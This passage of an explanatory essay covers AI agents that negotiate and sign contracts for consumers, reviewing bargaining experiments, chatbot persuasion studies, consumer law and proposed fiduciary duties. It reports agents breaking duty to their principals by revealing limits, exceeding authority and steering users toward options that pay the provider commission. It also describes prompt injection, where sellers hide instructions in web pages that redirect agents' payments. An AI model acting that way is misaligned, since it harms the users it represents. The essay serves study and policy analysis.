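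One persistent weakness was anchoring, where the first number mentioned influences the result too much. In 100 games where Claude Sonnet 4.5 bargained with a copy of itself, the correlation between the first offer and the final price was 0.78. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. The models also tended to open with the same round figures, such as 50, whatever the item was worth to the seller. The correlation doesn't prove bias, since a seller that opens high may also be slower to give way. But the seller always made the first offer in this game, as a shop does when it displays a price, so if the models do anchor, a shop could get more from them by starting higher.

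The six models also did not converge on a common way of bargaining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller but clearly worse as a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to do better than its opponents in both roles. Someone pleased with how their agent sold an old car could therefore be wrong to trust it to buy the next one.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports more encouraging results from 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A buyer who knew how much customers wanted had to agree on a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. The agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6 percent, and the strongest group never did, even though Liang and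 Xu had deliberately left out the approval steps and profit checks that companies normally add.

Accepting a loss-making contract is a similar mistake to breaking a budget, so a strong recent model would probably break budgets only rarely. An ordinary program can easily prevent the remaining cases by blocking any payment above a limit, but such a check can't show a buyer that $59 was a poor price for the table.

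Differences in who got the better share persisted with stronger models. When two OpenAI models bargained with each other, the buyer got 40 percent of the joint gain on average. Between two Google models the buyer got 50 percent, and between two of Alibaba's Qwen models 70 percent. Within one company's range, the better model got more, as in Project Deal. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against the same seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. But across companies, a more capable model didn't reliably get a larger share. Qwen's best model was highly capable and still kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to other companies' models. A person could choose an excellent model and do badly because it gives too much away as a seller, and they wouldn't learn this from its advertising.

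### How much do instructions help?

In Project Deal, good instructions mostly didn't make up for a weaker model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard and start with very low offers. When these participants sold things, they got about $6 more, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Buyers who gave these instructions didn't pay less either.

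For Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Colliander reports that Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus added about 0.12, six times as much.

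凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their person had ranked lower so that every agent would get one. Many people would do the same for a colleague, but these agents were being generous at their person's expense, on instructions Anthropic had written. Someone who gave their agent no such instruction might be surprised to learn that it had settled for less for a stranger's benefit.

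Other research finds that instructions matter much more. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Each agent then negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. An early version of the results covers about 120,000 negotiations with instructions from 253 people, and the totals later rose to 182,812 negotiations and 286 people. In the early version, all the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so the differences between them came from what people had written.

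Agents with warm, sympathetic instructions reached more deals than cold ones, and in the lease and job negotiations they earned more overall. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant ones got more. For example, suppose a warm agent closes nine deals out of ten and gains $8 on each, for $72 in total, while a tougher one gains $11 on each deal but closes only six, for $66. A tenant who badly wants one particular flat is better off with the warm agent, while one with three similar flats to choose from can risk losing a deal by using the tougher agent.

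Liang and Xu found an even stronger effect. They told each agent how costly delay was for each side, and varied the figure. This setting explained 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the agents divided the gain. A company can tell its agent to be patient regardless of what delay costs the company.

These results probably differ because "be ruthless" mainly changes how an agent talks, while a statement about patience affects which offers are worth refusing. Ordinary users will readily tell an agent to be tough or polite but may never think to mention that they're in no hurry. A company that runs thousands of negotiations, however, can try different settings and keep whichever earns the most.

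### Bargaining with a company's AI

Companies already use AI to negotiate with people. Walmart has too many small suppliers for its staff to bargain with each one, so since about 2022 it has used software from Pactum to renegotiate their contracts. Liang and Xu name Boeing and BP among the large buyers that use similar services. In an early Walmart pilot in Canada, the software reached agreements with 64 percent of participating suppliers, as Remko Van Hoek and colleagues reported in the Harvard Business Review in 2022. Walmart saved about 1.5 percent on average and got more time to pay its bills.

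Consent is easier to find here than when two programs trade. A person at the supplier reads each offer, can take time to think and, unlike a customer faced with standard-form terms, can make a counteroffer. But Walmart decides in advance how far its software may go, and the supplier doesn't know that limit. The 64 percent figure shows that many suppliers preferred the new terms to no agreement, but not how much more they could have got. A small business that now waits longer for its money may have given up more than Walmart gained.

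Individuals can also use such negotiators. On Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, a system called FishBargain haggles for private sellers.

There is less evidence on how people fare against AI negotiators. Liang and Xu describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people played retailers and language models played their suppliers. The models behaved much as human suppliers do, but bargained stably only when given a minimum profit. People can therefore exploit a badly instructed AI negotiator, although a company would presumably notice the losses and fix the instructions.

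In the competition, 259 people also completed 1,550 negotiations against the agents. Vaccaro and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how people felt after each negotiation, and the ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with those of AI counterparts. Warm agents left their AI counterparts with a better impression, so they probably do the same with people.

In the competition, warm agents satisfied the other side partly by taking less for themselves. A company could use a warm agent that doesn't make these concessions, and its customers might still be satisfied. Satisfaction is therefore a poor sign of whether they got a good deal.

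### What the principal can't see

Suppose the traveller's agent has found a refundable holiday for $2,900, and the seller offers $100 off if the agent gives up the right to a refund. If the traveller has a 2 percent chance of cancelling, the refund right is worth about $58, so the agent should accept. But if the traveller's father is ill and the chance of cancelling is 10 percent, the right is worth $290, and accepting loses the traveller $190 on average. The break-even chance is about 3.4 percent. The traveller gave the agent only a budget and didn't mention their father.

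The agent then reports that it has saved $100. This is true, and the traveller has no reason to question it unless they have to cancel. Even then, they may blame the loss on bad luck. People normally learn to choose better by seeing the results of their choices, but here the traveller sees neither the offer the agent turned down nor the assumption behind its decision. Baronchelli (2026) writes in *Who governs the swarm?* that people will never see most exchanges between agents, only the outcomes.

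Human agents raise similar problems. People who sell a house through an estate agent can't tell whether another agent would have got more. They can at least look up what similar houses sold for, and the agent can ask a worried client an extra question. An AI agent could also look up comparable prices and ask extra questions if its provider designed it to.

Having the agent ask for approval before it commits would help, but perhaps less than expected. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. Some decisions had more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomly set which one the agent favoured. The analysts went along with the agent's choice 86 percent of the time. Following a reasonable suggestion isn't a mistake, but a different random setting would have led many of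 these experts to a different answer in their own field. A traveller who gets one recommended package and an "approve" button will probably defer at least as often.

So the traveller's approval is good evidence that they consented to the price and to whatever the agent's message explained, but weak evidence that they would have chosen this holiday over the ones the agent passed over, or would have accepted the seller's $100.

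### People who would never have bargained

For many people, the alternative to a mediocre AI negotiator is not negotiating at all. The owner of the broken bike is better off with the $38 Haiku got for it than with an unsold bike. Most of the Project Deal participants said they would do it again, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. Many people dislike haggling or are bad at it, and some are afraid that asking for a better salary will make them look greedy. An agent can ask for them at almost no cost. Vaccaro, whose views Colliander reports from the Financial Times, thinks that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. She also warns that gaps in bargaining power could widen if the strongest agents go mainly to the people with the most money.

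Agents might also make standard-form terms negotiable. A few students in Plaut and Bartlett's music-site experiment paid to change terms when they could. A traveller's agent could ask every travel company to drop its arbitration clause or stop sharing data, and a company's agent could quote a price for doing so. A traveller who declined to pay $5 to remove the clause would have considered it, which almost no customer does today. None of these experiments tested whether agents can negotiate such changes well. Companies would also have to let their agents change the terms, and a company that profits from a clause because customers overlook it has little reason to quote a price for removing it.

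How much an agent helps also depends on what people are competing for. When similar goods are plentiful, someone with a weaker agent can still buy a table but pays a few dollars more for it. When two people want the same flat or job, the one with the weaker agent may end up with nothing, and may never learn that the agent was the reason.

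## How can AI manipulate the person, or the agent, who accepts?

A company can get a better deal by bargaining well or by manipulating the other side, which means bypassing their judgment. Manipulation matters more for consent than hard bargaining does, because agreement obtained by manipulation isn't voluntary, however clear the terms were. With AI, a company can use a chatbot to manipulate the person who will accept the terms, or a web page to manipulate the software that accepts them for that person.

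### Information, persuasion and manipulation

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), the law professor Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect, whether or not the influence is hidden. A seller who offers good reasons isn't manipulating anyone under either definition, even if they badly want the sale.

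A rough test for a sales conversation draws on both definitions. Take one thing the seller's chatbot says, and imagine that the customer knows whether it is true and why the company's system chose it. If the message would then lose most of its force, it is manipulative. Suppose a travel company's chatbot is selling the traveller a $180 insurance policy, and the traveller has mentioned that their father is ill:

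- The chatbot says the policy costs $180 and pays out if illness forces a cancellation. This is plain information, and knowing why the company provides it changes nothing.
- It says the father's illness makes a cancellation more likely. This is persuasion, because the traveller can see what the company wants and weigh the reason. (If the policy excludes existing illnesses, as many do, the same sentence is misleading.)
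- It says the offer ends in ten minutes, which is false. The message is worthless once the traveller knows that.
- It says the traveller would never forgive themselves if something went wrong. The system chose these words because its data shows that anxious customers buy late at night. Nothing in the message is false, but most people who learned this would probably discount it.

A weakness of the test is that people can't reliably predict how they would react to learning such things. Experimenters can partly get around this by telling participants afterwards and letting them change their minds.

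### Dark patterns before chatbots

Companies used dark patterns long before they had chatbots. These are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box or a cancel button that takes six clicks to find.

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how much manipulative interface design raises acceptance in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They falsely told a large sample of American adults that they had been enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, free for six months and then billed monthly. Of those shown plain "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, 11.3 percent accepted. A mild design offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options" and added steps to refusing, and 25.8 percent accepted. An aggressive design also made people who tried to refuse sit through timed screens about identity theft and answer a confusing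 question, and 41.9 percent accepted.

When a page used dark patterns, people accepted at about the same rate whether the plan cost $8.99 or $38.99 a month. Aggressive dark patterns made people angry but mild ones didn't, so a company that tracked complaints would learn to prefer the mild ones. The mild patterns also worked better on people with less education.

In a further experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested designs one at a time. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing were the most effective, while messages urging people to act now made no measurable difference. A chatbot can similarly leave out a fact, phrase a question confusingly or keep asking after a refusal, and it can adjust these tactics to the replies it gets.

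### Chatbots that promote products

The best evidence on purchases is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better or worse than the rest on average. Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books up the results. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

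After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. The table shows the average score.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once told |
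|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 points down |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 points down |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about 5 points down |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5 points down |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about 5 points down |

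The search page barely influenced anyone, since people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. With the persuasive chatbot, about 39 more people in every 100 chose one. The effect came from what the chatbot said, since showing the same books first with neutral descriptions made no reliable difference. The five models were about equally persuasive.

The labels didn't reduce the effect by a statistically reliable margin, which weakens the case for any rule that relies on disclosure. The chatbot was about 20 points less persuasive when it hid its intent, but only 14.6 percent of the participants in that condition reported noticing any bias. A company worried about its reputation might accept less persuasion to lower the chance that people notice the bias.

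It is less clear how much of this was manipulation. In each group, only 30 to 39 percent of participants kept their book, so most valued it at less than a dollar. It's easy to influence a choice that people care so little about. Among those who had kept a book after talking to a persuasive chatbot, roughly one in seven gave it up when told about the sponsorship. By the test above, the promotion clearly manipulated those people. The others may have come to want the book for reasons they still accepted, or may not have thought it worth changing their minds.

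People would think more about a $2,900 holiday than about a free e-book, and they might compare the holiday with other offers. They might think less about an arbitration clause than about the e-book, because people don't shop for arbitration clauses. No experiment of this kind has tested whether a chatbot can talk people into accepting one. Evidence from real purchases is also limited. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) points out that counting advice and decisions in logs of real conversations doesn't measure the same thing as a randomised experiment. A log can show that someone bought what a chatbot recommended, but not what they would have bought without it.

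### Evidence borrowed from politics

Warnings about AI salesmanship often rest on experiments about opinions. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions against a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81 percent higher than against a human debater. If a human debater had a 40 percent chance of persuading someone, GPT-4 would have about a 55 percent chance. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a person.

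A much larger study found little benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about political issues. Tailoring the arguments to the person changed the persuasive effect by less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. The most persuasive versions made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

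These results apply only partly to contracts. A buyer has to pay, whereas someone who reports a new opinion in a survey gives up nothing. Personal data is also more useful for selling than for political persuasion, because a seller can use it to work out what a customer can afford, how urgently they need something and when they tend to give in. *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (Sandra Matz and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to a purchase. It found that advertisements ChatGPT had matched to people's personalities influenced them more than unmatched ones, but these were single messages, and people mostly rated them without buying anything. The finding about false claims probably matters most for contracts. A company that rewards its chatbot only for sales may end up with one that misdescribes the terms, even if nobody there intended it.

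### Tricks that work on agents

Dark patterns can manipulate AI agents, even though agents don't get tired or embarrassed. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on sites that each contained a single dark pattern, and the agents fell for it 41 percent of the time on average. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used 700 tasks, 100 of them from real websites. Dark patterns steered leading agents to the designer's intended outcome in more than 70 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for people.

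Larger models and models that reasoned for longer did worse in *DECEPTICON*, perhaps because they were better at following what the page seemed to require. Models have become far more capable since then, so the percentages are out of date. The result is still a reason not to assume that capability alone solves the problem.

Agents have weaknesses of their own. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to take the first acceptable offer, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as offering better quality. People hiring a builder usually wait for a few quotes. If their agents don't, sellers will compete on speed instead of quality.

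*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a mock online shop and varied the position, price, reviews and labels of its products. A product's position on the page affected how often agents chose it, though different models favoured different positions. Agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to favour those with the platform's endorsement. Labels seem to affect agents more than they affected Salvi and colleagues' readers, so a seller has more to gain from promoting a product without the sponsored label. Small changes to a product's description could also win a seller many more sales.

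The most serious weakness is that a language model processes its user's instructions and a seller's web page in the same way, as text. A seller can therefore plant instructions in its content, which security researchers call prompt injection. A person looking at the page would never notice some of these instructions. In Microsoft's market, planted instructions made GPT-4o and two smaller models send all their payments to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every trick the researchers tried.

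Developers have reduced this risk with training and filters. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that planted instructions succeeded against an early version of its browser agent in 23.6 percent of attempts without special defences and 11.2 percent with them. By November 2025 it reported a rate of about 1 percent for a newer model, on a different set of attacks. If 1 percent of attacks still succeeded, a hostile page that 100,000 agents visited would manipulate about 1,000 of them.

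A person who falls for a trick may remember the countdown clock or confusing question that misled them. But when an agent books the wrong holiday, its user sees a confirmation and can't tell whether the seller deceived the agent or the agent made an ordinary mistake.

### When the agent's provider profits

The chatbot in the e-book experiment favoured sponsored books because its operator had told it to, so no seller had to trick it. A company that provides an agent can likewise tell it to favour options that earn the company money. Suppose the traveller's agent finds two similar holidays. One costs $2,700 and earns the provider nothing. The other costs $2,900 and earns it a 5 percent commission, or $145. The agent recommends the more expensive one and tells the traveller that it is well reviewed and within budget.

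Everything in that message is true, but it left out the other holiday, so the traveller has lost $200. They will probably approve, just as the analysts in Anthropic's experiment mostly went along with what their agent had chosen. Asking for approval can then leave the traveller worse off, because the provider gains a record of consent to a choice it arranged.

When OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee didn't influence which products the chatbot showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled the checkout. This may well be convenient for the buyer, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a merchant ranks higher for the buyer's convenience or because it pays OpenAI a fee.

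A shop's own agent has an even simpler conflict of interest. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (July 2026), by Christoph Busch, warns that a merchant's agent may steer customers to the merchant's own products in ways they can't see. An agent with access to someone's email and bank account also holds a lot of information that a seller would pay for. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, by Ben Winters, calls agents a "dream scenario" for pricing based on personal data.

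### What current law forbids

Contract law lets people escape deals that someone obtained unfairly. Under the American law of misrepresentation, a person can usually cancel a contract if they justifiably relied on a false statement that was either fraudulent or important to the deal. The ten-minute deadline would qualify if it led the traveller to buy. The remark about never forgiving themselves would not qualify, because it states no fact.

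Undue influence covers unfair persuasion even when no one lies. The persuader must dominate the other person, or have a relationship with them that justifies trusting the persuader not to act against their welfare. Typical cases involve carers and elderly relatives. A travel company's sales bot hardly fits either description, but an assistant that someone has confided in for two years might. If the assistant's provider did the persuading, the seller can generally still hold the traveller to the contract, provided it acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the undue influence and has relied on the deal.

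Public authorities have broader rules. In the United States, the FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had made Prime hard to cancel and had enrolled customers without proper consent, although most of them had clicked something.

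The European Union's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise take. Leaving out information can be misleading, so the Directive could apply to the agent that hid the $2,700 holiday. The Directive also bans search results that conceal payments for a higher ranking, and this ban probably covers an AI agent's list of products.

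Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI manipulation outright. A system breaches it only if all of these conditions are met:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, or are meant to.
- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
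- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same harm threshold. The threshold excludes most everyday contracts. Losing the price of an e-book certainly falls below it, and losing $200 on a holiday almost certainly does too. Persuading a pensioner to put her savings into a worthless investment would probably exceed it. The Act also counts harm to groups and harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could argue that taking $5 from each of ten million people is significant, but it is too early to rely on that argument. The Act's preamble adds that lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself.

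### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November. The act would replace the 2005 Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, and *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a timetable under which it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

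Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. An annex would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances, and the Commission could add more. Current EU rules on manipulative interfaces cover only online platforms, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new ban would close this gap. In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. The ban has no harm threshold like the one in the AI Act, so it could apply to a chatbot that manipulates someone into buying a $180 insurance policy.

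Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act would cover AI agents and any other software that can conclude contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, describes how it would work. When people first use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none, and they could change this choice at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to show them the main facts about the deal. The article would not cover financial services, and Article 27 would relax some duties to provide information when both sides use software.

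If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the user's confirmation, whatever setting the user chose. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that Busch says this should stop AI agents from becoming "double agents".

In the holiday example, the agent would have to tell the traveller about the $145. That is a real improvement on silence, but warnings and labels did little to weaken the chatbot's influence in the e-book experiment. Also showing the best commission-free holiday would help the traveller decide. The rule may matter more for its effect on providers. As William Fry points out, an agent funded by subscriptions could shop without interruptions, while one funded by commissions would have to stop and ask each time. That gives providers a commercial reason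 to avoid commissions.

Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights thinks the proposal leaves too much to users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), she welcomes the ban on dark patterns but criticises the rules on addictive features, which mostly require an off switch. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where repeated choices frustrated people and their frustration became an argument against the law. She leaves the rules on AI agents for separate analysis, but her criticism could apply to them too, because someone who has confirmed twenty commissions for groceries is unlikely to study the next one.

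The proposal is also weaker on personalised advertising than the option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this option included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The proposed text bans targeting based on profiles only when it is aimed at minors or uses sensitive data, such as health data.

### When the consumer's software is deceived

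Much of this law depends on the EU's hypothetical average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A chatbot that learns what persuades each customer can exploit weaknesses that this consumer doesn't have. The Court of Justice softened the test in *Compass Banca* (2024), accepting that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. Before the proposal appeared, the consumer group BEUC had asked in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) for an updated definition of the average consumer, while Busch and colleagues wanted to keep the existing one but take account of how digital systems make people vulnerable.

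The proposal changes the test for vulnerable consumers. Alongside age, disability and credulity, it lists a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal finds the wording too narrow, which seems right for AI. A traveller who gets an anxious message late at night is tired and worried, which helps the company but is not a grave circumstance.

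The average-consumer standard works even less well when a seller deceives an agent. Suppose a hotel hides text on its page that makes AI agents choose its most expensive room. A person wouldn't notice the text, so the hotel could argue that it had deceived no consumer. CERRE's July 2026 paper found that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but gives no equivalent protection to the agents that act for them.

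The proposed Article 10 narrows the gap but may not close it. It still refers to consumers, but it also covers interfaces likely to "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers" in other ways. If the law counts an agent's purchase as the traveller's own, a trick that changes the purchase has distorted the traveller's economic behaviour. Courts should accept this argument, because it would be perverse to make the traveller pay for the agent's click but treat the click as a machine's when the traveller complains of a trick. The preamble also supports the argument, since it states that people who use an agent keep their consumer rights. It would be simpler for Parliament to add a sentence saying that the ban covers deceiving a consumer's software.

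American regulators have a similar difficulty with the word "deceptive", because the test is whether a practice would mislead a reasonable consumer. The rule against unfair practices fits planted instructions better, because it depends on whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the harm. Someone whose agent obeyed text they couldn't see could hardly have avoided it.

In *Renault v FleetPro* (2007), an English judge saw no objection in principle to finding fraudulent misrepresentation when the false statement is made to a computer acting for a company. A car dealer had entered a discount code for airline pilots into Renault's ordering system for customers who weren't pilots. The same reasoning would protect a traveller whose AI agent received false information from a hotel. If the hotel had planted instructions for the agent, it would also have trouble relying on the rules that usually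 bind people to unexpected purchases, because it would know that the traveller didn't intend the result.

Manipulation is harder to judge when it involves no lie. A hotel may discover that agents prefer the first offer they get, or choose rooms with "quiet" in the description, and design its page accordingly. If the room is quiet, the hotel has only described it well. A ban on influencing agents would cover good descriptions as well as tricks, so regulators need a way to distinguish them. They could run several agents on the page with and without the suspicious feature, and check whether the agents chose differently and whether the difference served their users. Regulators can run this test on the agents people use, though not on the "average consumer", who is hypothetical.

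## What should an AI agent owe to the people on both sides?

People who hire someone to negotiate for them can't check everything that person does. The law therefore usually makes the representative a fiduciary, who must put the client's interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) lists doctors, lawyers, company officers and investment advisers among those with such duties. These professionals know things their clients don't, and could take advantage of it. The user of an AI agent likewise can't see which offers the agent turned down or why, so it matters whether anyone has a duty to make the agent act in the user's interest.

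### From human duties to software

The Restatement (Third) of Agency sets out the duties human agents in the United States owe their principals. A court or regulator could require a rough equivalent of each duty from an AI agent's provider.

| Duty | What a human agent must do | What a provider could have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit and take no secret profit | Make the agent rank offers without regard to what each one pays the provider |
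| Obedience | Stay within the authority given and follow lawful instructions | Block purchases that break a stated limit, and make the agent ask when an instruction is unclear |
| Care | Work with normal competence and diligence | Test the agent before release, monitor it and fix known faults |
| Confidentiality | Keep the principal's secrets | Keep budgets, deadlines and private facts out of messages to sellers |
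| Disclosure | Tell the principal what they would want to know | Make the agent report unusual terms, close alternatives and its own mistakes |

The duty of loyalty adds the most to ordinary consumer law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical platform that secretly tells its shopping agent to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. The user gets the right item within budget and notices nothing wrong, but agency law treats the disloyalty itself as a harm. A human agent who earned the secret $145 commission on the $2,900 holiday would normally have to hand it to the traveller, even if the holiday was worth the price.

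Human agents can keep a commission if the principal agrees to it after learning the relevant facts. A line in the provider's terms saying it "may receive payments from partners" would hardly count as such agreement, because the traveller almost certainly hasn't read it.

Obedience is harder to translate because most instructions are incomplete. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, suggests placing an agent's discretion under a general duty of loyalty. He also describes the option of training agents to be "humble", meaning uncertain about what their principal wants and therefore more likely to ask. An agent told only "under $3,000" could have asked whether the traveller might have to cancel, and that question would have brought up the father's illness.

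A human agent's duty of care depends on what other agents do. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the standard as the care "normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances", with more expected of agents who have special skills. If most AI agents reveal their users' budgets, a provider could argue that its agent is no worse than normal. Courts could avoid this by comparing the agent with a competent person doing the same job, particularly when the provider advertises the agent as a replacement for a human.

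### Who would owe these duties?

An AI agent has no money and can't be sued, so the duties have to fall on a company. Often several are involved, as when one trains the model, another builds a travel agent on it, and a third pays for referrals. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that companies should owe duties for what they control. Whoever decides what the system optimises for would owe loyalty in that decision, and whoever monitors and updates the system would owe care. Companies that share control would share the duties.

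Lange thinks a company with control over a user is a fiduciary only if it has also undertaken to act in the user's interest and the user reasonably relies on that. Control alone isn't enough, since employers have a lot of control over their workers' lives without being fiduciaries. A company can make this undertaking by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites them to depend on it. In Lange's view, a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal information already meets the test. A price-comparison tool that someone uses once probably doesn't, but there is a good case that an agent that spends $2,900 on a single instruction does.

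The argument doesn't extend easily to people who download a model and run it themselves. The model's developer may not know they exist, and there may be no one else in a position to owe them anything.

### Testing an agent's loyalty

Fiduciary duties would mean little if nobody could tell when an agent broke them. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested agents in 252 situations, such as refund disputes, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each had seven versions, with the other side's tactics varying between them. The agent received a limit it must not cross, and sometimes documents it could share only with permission. In 30 percent of situations, its simulated principal tightened the limit partway through. An agent passed only if it reached the right outcome without crossing its limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret.

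A simple program with fixed rules passed 92 percent of the time, so the task was possible. The 17 language models passed between 6 and 75 percent of the time. Of all the agreements the models reached, 48 percent involved at least one breach of duty. The worst model revealed its principal's limit in 80 percent of negotiations and the best in 2 percent.

The simple program normally captured 70 percent of the gain available to its principal. When Liu added one sentence stating the principal's limit, it captured none, because the other side offered exactly that limit and refused to move.

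Liu deliberately made the scripted opponent harsher than most of today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit such information. The tested models all had downloadable weights and ran with their reasoning turned off or set low, so leading commercial agents would probably do better. Still, the test shows that an outsider can use a record of the negotiation to check whether an agent met several fiduciary duties. It also suggests that telling an agent to be loyal isn't enough, since neither extra instructions nor a software guard substantially raised the pass rate of the one model Liu tried them on.

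### What providers promise now

The terms of the main AI assistants contain nothing like these duties. Loyal Agents, a project on what AI agents owe their users, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood on 19 April 2026. None expressly ruled out an agency or fiduciary relationship with the user. But all four left most of the risk with users, by offering the service "as is" or making users responsible for relying on its output. Paying for a subscription did not substantially change this.

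Google's general terms, which cover Gemini, limited the company's liability to $200 or 12 months of fees, whichever was greater. Grok's limit was the greater of $100 or the fees paid. A traveller on a free plan who lost $2,900 through an agent's mistake could recover very little under either, unless a court refused to apply the limit. Grok's terms also prohibited using Grok for "high-stakes automated decisions" affecting legal or material rights. The provider could perhaps argue that a user who let Grok accept an arbitration clause had broken that rule.

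Terms for businesses were more explicit. Those from OpenAI stated that the company and its customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors". Providers often revise such documents, so some details may have changed since April. The project's archive includes four earlier versions of consumer terms from the first half of 2025.

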